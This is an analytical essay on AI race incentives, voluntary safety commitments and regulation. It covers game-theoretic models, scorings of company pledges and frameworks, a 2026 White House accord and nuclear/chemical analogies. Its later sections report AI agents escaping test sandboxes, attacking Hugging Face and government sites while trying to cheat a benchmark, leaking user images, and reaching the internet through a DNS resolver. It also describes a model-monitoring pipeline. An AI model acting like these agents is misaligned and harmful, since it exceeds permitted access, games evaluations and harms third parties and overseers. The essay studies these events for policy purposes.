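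A common rule can cap risk instead of setting research shares directly. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the risk that each company may create in a month, for example to 1%, with outside assessors judging the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that such a ceiling conflicts with a promise to end the delay by some date. If safety research goes badly, keeping to the ceiling means a longer delay, and keeping to the deadline means more risk. A regulator could promise both only if it knew that safety research would be productive enough to meet both. In the table, for example, limiting the delay to 12 months raises the chance of catastrophe under a common rule from 6% to 47%.

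### When punishing risk-takers backfires

A common rule on speed makes sense only if slowing down is worth it, and when a technology is new, nobody may know whether it is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a simpler model to study this problem in *To regulate or not*. Two teams race for a large prize. A safe team moves at speed 1 and gives up a small part of its payoff each round to take precautions. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more rather than calculate the best one.

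In a short race, the prize matters far more than the cost of precautions or earnings along the way. The table shows what a team earns per round in such a race if *s* = 1.5, where 1 is the whole prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team would need to win it.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − *p*) | 0.75 × (1 − *p*) |

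Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 is more than 0.75 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.33. But safe behaviour spreads through copying only if it earns more than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 0.5 to be more than 2.25 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.78. For any speed *s*, the two boundaries for *p* are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

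When *p* is above 0.78, disaster is so likely that teams become safe without any rule. Below 0.33, teams take risks and are better off for it, because the prize arrives sooner. Between 0.33 and 0.78, private and collective interests conflict. At *p* = 0.6, for example, two safe teams earn 0.5 each and two unsafe teams earn only 0.3 each, but an unsafe team with a safe rival earns 0.6. More competitors widen this range. With five teams, it runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

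The payoffs also imply two different problems in the middle zone. Up to *p* = 0.67, a team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a team would prefer to be safe if it were sure its rival would be, but the teams end up unsafe because they can't count on each other.

Punishing all unsafe behaviour helps in the middle zone but does harm in the low-risk zone. At *p* = 0.2, two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each and two safe teams earn 0.5 each, so a penalty that makes everyone safe lowers both teams' payoffs. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a version in which a safe team can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed, and called such penalties "a double-edged sword". Rewards that speed up safe teams did not cause the same over-regulation. A regulator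 could avoid the problem by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would have to know *p* and *s* to tell which zone the race was in.

### A pledge with a penalty for breaking it

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting each team offer to commit itself to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect if both teams offer. If a team then behaves unsafely, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A team that never made the commitment can take risks without punishment.

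In the low-risk zone, teams that openly decline to commit come to dominate, so the prize still arrives early. In the high-risk zone, teams act safely without a commitment. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most common teams are those that commit, keep their word and punish partners that don't. The regulator doesn't need to know which zone applies, because teams choose for themselves whether to commit.

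Teams in the middle zone don't all decline to commit, because declining gives them no head start. Committed teams act safely only with partners that have also committed, so if a rival declines, they go unsafe too. At *p* = 0.6, a team that declines ends up in a race between two unsafe teams and earns 0.3, while two teams that commit and keep their commitment earn 0.5 each.

The result depends on the penalty. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that break their pledges survive. With no penalty, a team at *p* = 0.6 could sign, act unsafely and earn 0.6 from a partner that trusted it. The model therefore supports enforced pledges but not bare promises. It also assumes that each team can see whether its partner has been safe, which makes enforcement easy, whereas a rival of the developer that cut its tests from six weeks to two might never find out.

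In the model, teams are kept from refusing to sign because a competitor would respond by dropping its own precautions, which would be worrying if real companies did it. The commitments are also agreements between only two teams, and Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to later work. With five frontier developers, one refusal might undo an agreement among the other four.

A bigger problem is that the model puts the risk of disaster only on the team that takes it, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as low. Han and colleagues tested a variation of their 2019 model in which a disaster also hurts the safe rival, and found the same zones in a short race. This makes sense, because a safe team with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. But the variation still leaves out harm to people who aren't in the race.

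Suppose that at *p* = 0.2 each race has a 20% chance of one disaster, and that the harm to the public equals the value of the prize. Two unsafe teams together gain 0.2 more than two safe ones, but the public's expected loss, on the same scale, is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The risk-taking is good for the teams but bad overall, and they can continue it because they have the right to decline the pledge. The hazard externality is therefore a reason to make practices that protect the public from severe harm binding on developers that don't volunteer.

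These models may also overstate how competitive the race is. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing work mostly assumes a winner-takes-all contest, although developers can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety benchmarks or testing each other's models. Gan's model is less all-or-nothing, since a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. Han and colleagues' 2019 paper also covers long races, in which earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize. In these races, safe behaviour spreads at a much wider range of risk levels. For part of that range, the paper recommends encouraging more risk-taking, but it again does not count harm to outsiders.

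### Restraint without a regulator

Voluntary restraint looks more promising in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. Firms that "pace" keep their capabilities level with safety research and create no risk.

Whether firms can keep pacing depends on how the danger from racing compares with the extra profit. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the suitably averaged hazard of racing is lower than that, both firms do better by racing and permanent pacing can't last. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, with no offsetting gain from a slower rival. If the hazard is higher than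 (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm would rather slow down even against a rival that always races.

In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both racing and pacing are stable. A firm that is slightly ahead and slows down to let its rival catch up does well if the rival then paces too. If the rival never slows down, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

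Firms can hold each other to pacing without a regulator by threatening that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never gets too high for racing to be a believable threat, this works exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. A bare pledge can therefore help in this model, though not in Gan's. When two outcomes are stable and both firms prefer the same one, a public pledge can help them settle on it, because neither has a reason to break the pledge while the other keeps it. However, the disaster must threaten the firms' own profits, and each firm must notice quickly if the other speeds up.

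Hidden progress can undermine pacing. Suppose a firm can keep its newest models secret for six months. With *g* at 0.5, it can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are developing at full speed. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay in detection is short enough, but when the hazard is very high, it can last whatever the delay.

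Faster safety research and greater patience about profits both widen the range of conditions in which firms can restrain themselves, but neither guarantees restraint. Even when safety research moves almost as fast as a firm can, firms can get stuck in a race if the hazard is low enough.

### What rivals should know about each other

The effect of openness depends on what rivals learn and when. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when teams know nothing of each other's progress, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see. Gan's model adds a case in which developers share the research itself and the race ends.

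| What rivals learn | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How capable each team is, before a single choice about safety | Armstrong and colleagues | More risk than if nobody knew anything |
| How fast a rival is progressing, while there is time to respond | Fudenberg and Koh | Restraint is easier to sustain |
| The research findings themselves, at once | Gan | Nobody can get ahead |

Gan's result follows from the same hurdle as before. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. Extra research by one developer then advances all of them equally, so that developer gains no advantage over the others. It also makes the shared frontier more dangerous. Each developer therefore weighs the delay and the hazard in the same proportion as the industry as a whole, and its hurdle falls to *r*, as it does under a common rule.

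In practice, developers would not share their findings fully or immediately. A developer that published a few months late would have a head start of a few months, and one that kept its best ideas private would be racing its rivals again. Companies have strong reasons to do both, so full sharing would probably need its own common rule. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out, and people who might misuse them.

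Seeing what a rival is doing can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing but can't start again. If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can solve this, but when firms have only moderate trust that their rivals are rational, detection that is only somewhat faster can undermine an agreement to stop early. Each firm then loses little by continuing until its rival has stopped, so each wants to stop second. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

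For developers that can adjust their speed, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside group such as METR that follows a company's internal research and reports on its progress before release. Rivals would learn how far the company had got, but not the methods behind its models. This would shorten the period in which a company can race unseen.

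## How voluntary norms work and how well they have held

In Gan's model, developers break any promise to slow down because each gains by cheating. Real companies keep some promises that no regulator could enforce, which suggests that breaking a promise can hurt a company even without a legal penalty. Journalists, employees, rivals, courts and legislators can all punish a broken promise, but only under certain conditions.

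### What can hold a company to its word

Bad publicity sometimes changes a company's behaviour quickly. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* and model a market in which the press is the only check on developers. Customers decide whether to adopt a product, and some of them follow a news outlet that judges the product's safety correctly with probability *q*.

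Suppose a developer earns 10 from each customer who adopts its product, and making the product safe costs 4 per customer. If every customer follows the outlet, and the outlet is right with probability *q*, a safe developer expects 10*q* − 4 per customer and an unsafe one expects 10(1 − *q*). Safety is more profitable only if *q* is above 0.7. If safety costs 8, the outlet has to be right more than 90% of the time.

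News about product safety also has to be cheap, because when almost every product is safe, customers do better by adopting one without paying for the news. Once enough customers stop reading it, unsafe products become profitable again. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' simulations, safe development collapses if the news is too unreliable, or if either the news or the safety work costs too much.

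In this model, customers suffer the harm themselves, so they have a reason to heed a warning from the press. The press has a harder job with frontier AI, because many customers would keep using an AI model that might help a stranger build a weapon. Reporters also depend on leaks and disclosures. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI defended its handling of the incident partly by pointing out that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

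Employees can pressure a company into making a promise but may not be able to make the company keep it. After staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google later took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, fired employees who protested against it, and dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

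Companies also copy each other. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published their own. Imitation wasn't the only cause, since many developers had promised a framework at the Seoul summit the year before. Imitation can also lower standards, because a company that sees a rival drop a practice has an excuse to drop it too. In court, common practice counts as evidence of reasonable care, so an injured person has a weaker case against a company for skipping a practice that few others follow.

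The threat of a law may be the strongest of these pressures, but only if companies believe it. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a series of security incidents, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company that believed him had less reason to fear that the federal government would act if it broke a pledge.

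### Speed, detail and room to revise

The first advantage of voluntary rules is that a company can adopt them faster than a legislature can pass a law. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitored all use of Astra with tools, not just its training and evaluation.

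Few legislatures could have written the details of OpenAI's monitoring procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

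Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. A company can try a safety practice and replace it if it does little. If the practice works, lawmakers have evidence that a mandate would be practical. Wildeford contrasts voluntary rules with America's National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. But a company is also free to drop an effective practice just because it is expensive, so the case for voluntary norms depends partly on how companies have used that freedom.

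### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

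The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on commitments that matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk that the commitments listed, and only those two had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

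Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right. The commitment had three indicators, so the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most two points each, or 10 of a possible 48 (20.8%).

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most commitments didn't include a promise to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep details of its security private. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and related measures, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark.

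The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better. More than a year after the first companies signed, the public still had no reliable way to tell which companies had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future pledge publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they have done about each commitment.

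### What safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks are longer and more specific than the White House commitments, but many of their promises are still loose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

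SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest scorer, 8%. The median was 18%. These scores aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because SaferAI measured companies against the practices of mature, dangerous industries, a standard it acknowledged was aspirational. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

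Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. Scores were much lower for giving anyone the independence to challenge that decision. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Another six companies had promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one. G42's score of 24%, the third highest, warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

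The scores cover what companies wrote, and their conduct can fall short of it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card). An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the month after the model's release, omitted those limits. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Researchers can still learn from a late card, but no one can use it to object before the release.

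Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both weakened some of their promises without a clear explanation. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments through red-teaming and new threat models, but in its revised framework it wrote only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". SaferAI points out that internal practice may not have changed and that some of the original promises may have been badly judged, but outsiders can't tell without a record of the companies' reasons.

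### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks tie a company's precautions to what its competitors do. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model might not meet it if a rival's model were equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company consider how much risk a release would add compared with competitors' models.

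Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

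Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, withholding a similar model protects few people and drives customers away from the careful company. Conditional promises can also support cooperation. In Han and colleagues' model, if one team refuses to commit, its partner does not hold back either.

But a condition discourages bad behaviour only if the rival cares about losing the other developer's restraint. A reckless developer might welcome a careful one cutting its safety work in response, or might pay no attention. One developer's lapse can also spread. If company A relaxes its safeguards to match C, then B, which compares itself with both, has two reasons to follow. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival on safety limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer still influences how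 far everyone else can lower theirs.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which no longer committed it to pausing unilaterally.

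The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company argued that catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. In an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

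Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, some commenters pointed out that early writing about such policies had mentioned escape clauses and aimed mainly at influencing regulation. Others replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it lapsed whenever competitors refused to delay. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' promises.

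Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained itself at length, and it said that two years of using the policy had taught it what worked. By Barkett and colleagues' test, though, the end of the pause commitment looks more like drift than learning, because Anthropic's main argument was about competitors, not new safety findings. The argument may still be correct, but companies had always faced competitors, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company.

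### Escaped agents and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026, a series of incidents showed that models could do harm before their release. Developers test unreleased models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from other networks. In July, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from theirs, and hundreds of them took part in the cyberattack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, shut the agents down, and later reported that they had been trying to cheat on a benchmark test.

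OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Some involved cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

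The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to other systems in unintended ways.
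2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalties.

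Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called the accord only "a start". Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary White House document, as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. Gan objects that audits without a limit on speed do not change the incentive to race.

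The accord addresses a weakness that SaferAI had found in most frameworks, which promised little or no internal audit. Its signatories have now accepted two kinds of audit and a board committee. These measures, if carried out properly, would make it harder to run a company carelessly.

Outsiders may not be able to hold a company to account under the accord. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: an outside body can see what an organisation does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. Under the accord, the auditor may see a great deal but reports to a committee of the company's own board. The board can demand explanations and dismiss executives, but it also has a duty to shareholders, who may profit from an early release. No outside body can punish a company that ignores its auditor.

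### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's conduct in the same months is the best evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down without being ordered to. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Not all of its competitors followed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports Anthropic's position that it did not need to slow down.

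The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only after closing the gap and testing the system further. By 24 October it had resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which attributed the agent's access to a configuration error.

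There were several pressures, and their effects are hard to separate. Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. The September pause became public on the 25th, within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. That timing suggests the pause was a response to bad publicity. But Kahn quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as writing that all use of its most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that the company may have halted some work before the announcement. Even then, managers could have acted because they expected the news to come out.

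OpenAI's own voluntary framework, the Preparedness Framework, seems to have mattered as well. The company attributed the August slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A threshold that OpenAI had set in advance thus helped justify an expensive decision, as supporters of such frameworks hope. Nobody can know whether the threshold would have been enough without the attack.

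The law also had some influence on the pauses. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices fitted the emerging requirements of California and the European Union. It also faced possible claims from the organisations its agents had attacked.

The most important pressure on OpenAI may have been that the danger now threatened OpenAI itself. A developer whose agents break out of its sandbox can't fully trust its own network, and victims can trace the damage back to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down when a disaster threatens their own profits, and the same reasoning applies here. This incentive is weaker for harms that would appear long after a release, or that a criminal would cause with the model's help, because the developer would suffer less from them.

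The pauses also came after the damage. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The first pause lasted only two weeks, and the second didn't stop OpenAI's commercial work. On 29 September, four days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched a range of new products.

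OpenAI now favours a firmer approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the accord, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, as a goal it was still working towards.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

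Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves for longer, and two American examples turned out very differently. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the chemical industry's reputation everywhere, and at the end of the decade the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For years they assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

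Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 1,500 chemical companies, with more than 3,000 plants, from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from the federal register of toxic releases, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

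King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up improvement. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were also more likely to join, which suggests that some used membership as cover. Because companies chose whether to join, other differences between members and non-members could explain part of the result.

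Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that membership raised toxic air pollution relative to similar plants outside the programme, but reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, self-regulation helped with risks that already threatened companies with large losses, but not with those that mostly harmed other people.

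The nuclear industry built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That year the companies operating American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, regularly visit and grade each plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO revealed the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so that the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

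The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down reactors strengthened INPO's peer pressure. Rees shows this at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, which had to listen now that the plant was closed, and the company's top executives soon left.

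American reactors became more reliable over the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its own rules over the same period, and no comparable group of reactors operated without INPO. This makes the evidence for INPO's success weaker in design than King and Lenox's evidence against Responsible Care.

| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | White House accord |
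|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company | Inspectors from a shared institute | Company staff and an outside auditor |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the company and its association | The operator, its peers by grade, and the regulator | The company's board |
| What follows poor results | Little | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, possible closure by the regulator | Whatever the board decides |
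| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak when INPO began | Very strong |

Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share their methods and let another company's engineers inspect their plants. OpenAI and Google do compete, so OpenAI could hardly let Google's engineers inspect its training runs. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who work for none of the competitors, and a regulator that could act when a company ignored the inspectors.

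## Which practices to mandate and which to leave to judgement

A regulator with the power to punish a careless developer also has to decide what to demand of it. One answer is a safety floor, the minimum set of practices that every covered developer must carry out, with freedom to choose methods above it. The argument for a floor goes like this:

1. Competing developers each gain by skipping costly safety practices, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did.
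2. Experts agree that some of these practices reduce risk, and an outsider can check whether a developer has carried them out.
3. If the law requires an agreed, checkable practice of every competitor and penalises anyone who skips it, skipping stops being a way to win customers.
4. Other practices depend on knowledge that is changing quickly, so a rule that fixes today's method may direct effort to the wrong place.
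5. Developers can revise a method faster than lawmakers can revise a law.
6. Lawmakers should therefore mandate the agreed, checkable practices and leave the unsettled ones to expert judgement.

In the example of the six-week tests, launching early was profitable largely because it took customers from a rival. If the law makes both companies finish their tests, neither can take those customers by cutting its tests short.

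This holds only if the rule covers every competitor and the regulator catches those who break it. Otherwise the law slows down the developers that obey it, and a rival that cheats or operates abroad takes their customers.

The fifth step also has a problem, because competition gives developers a reason to misuse their freedom. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles, and for this reason they want regulators and outside parties to monitor compliance closely. Developers would still use their own judgement, but they would have to be able to defend it to someone else.

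### Five tests for a mandate

The case for mandating a practice depends on whether experts agree that it helps, whether an outsider can check it, whether the rule will still make sense in a few years, whether a developer that adopted the practice alone would fall behind its rivals, and how much damage the rule would do if it turned out to be wrong.

A simple calculation shows how the answers combine. Let *p* be the probability that a practice works, *s* the share of developers that would follow it without a law, and *c* the share of the rest that a law would bring into line. Each developer that follows the practice prevents harm *B* if it works and causes harm *L* if it backfires. Suppose also that developers left to themselves would drop a practice that backfired, while a law would hold them to it. The law then does good only through the developers it converts, but it can do harm through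 everyone who follows it. It is worth having if

*pBc*(1 − *s*) > (1 − *p*)*L*[*s* + *c*(1 − *s*)].

Expert agreement on a practice raises *p*, and rapid change in the technology lowers it. *c* is higher when the practice is easy to check, and *s* is lower when adopting the practice alone has a high cost.

Suppose *B* and *L* are both 10, half of all developers would follow the practice anyway, and the law would convert 80% of the others. If the practice is 90% likely to work, the expected benefit of a mandate is 3.6 per developer and the expected harm is 0.9. If it is only 60% likely to work, the benefit falls to 2.4 and the harm rises to 3.6, so the mandate's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit even though the practice probably works. But if nobody would adopt the practice voluntarily, a mandate is worthwhile even at 60%, with a benefit of 4.8 and a harm of 3.2.

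The assumption that developers drop harmful practices is optimistic. They may not notice the harm, or they may keep a useless practice because it is cheap and looks good.

The next table applies the five tests to eight practices. The grades are judgements, and experts would dispute some of them.

| Practice | Expert agreement | Ease of checking | Stability | Cost to a lone adopter | Harm if the rule is wrong | Treatment |
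|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High | Medium: silence is hard to spot | High | High: quiet rivals look safer | Low | Mandate |
| Whistleblower protection | High | High, through the courts | High | Low | Low | Mandate |
| Published safety framework | High | High | High | Low to medium | Low | Mandate |
| Security for model weights | High on the aim | Medium to high | Aim high, methods low | High | Medium | Mandate a level of protection, leave the methods open |
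| Pre-release capability tests | High on the need, lower on the choice of test | High | Low for any one test | High: they delay launch | Medium | Mandate testing, leave the tests open |
| Thresholds for stopping | High on having them, low on where | Medium | Low | Very high | High | Mandate setting them in advance, supervise the level |
| Alignment assessment | Low on method | Low | Low | Medium | High | Judgement, with disclosure |
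| Penalising a model's written reasoning | Many experts oppose it | Low | Low | Low | High | Do not require; mandate disclosure |

### What goes on the floor

Incident reporting is the easiest practice to justify mandating. A company that reports its accidents when its rivals don't looks more dangerous than they do, and OpenAI defended its handling of one incident partly by saying that no clear reporting standard existed. A common rule would remove that disadvantage and make that defence unavailable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, also points out that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what goes wrong after release. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time but does little other damage.

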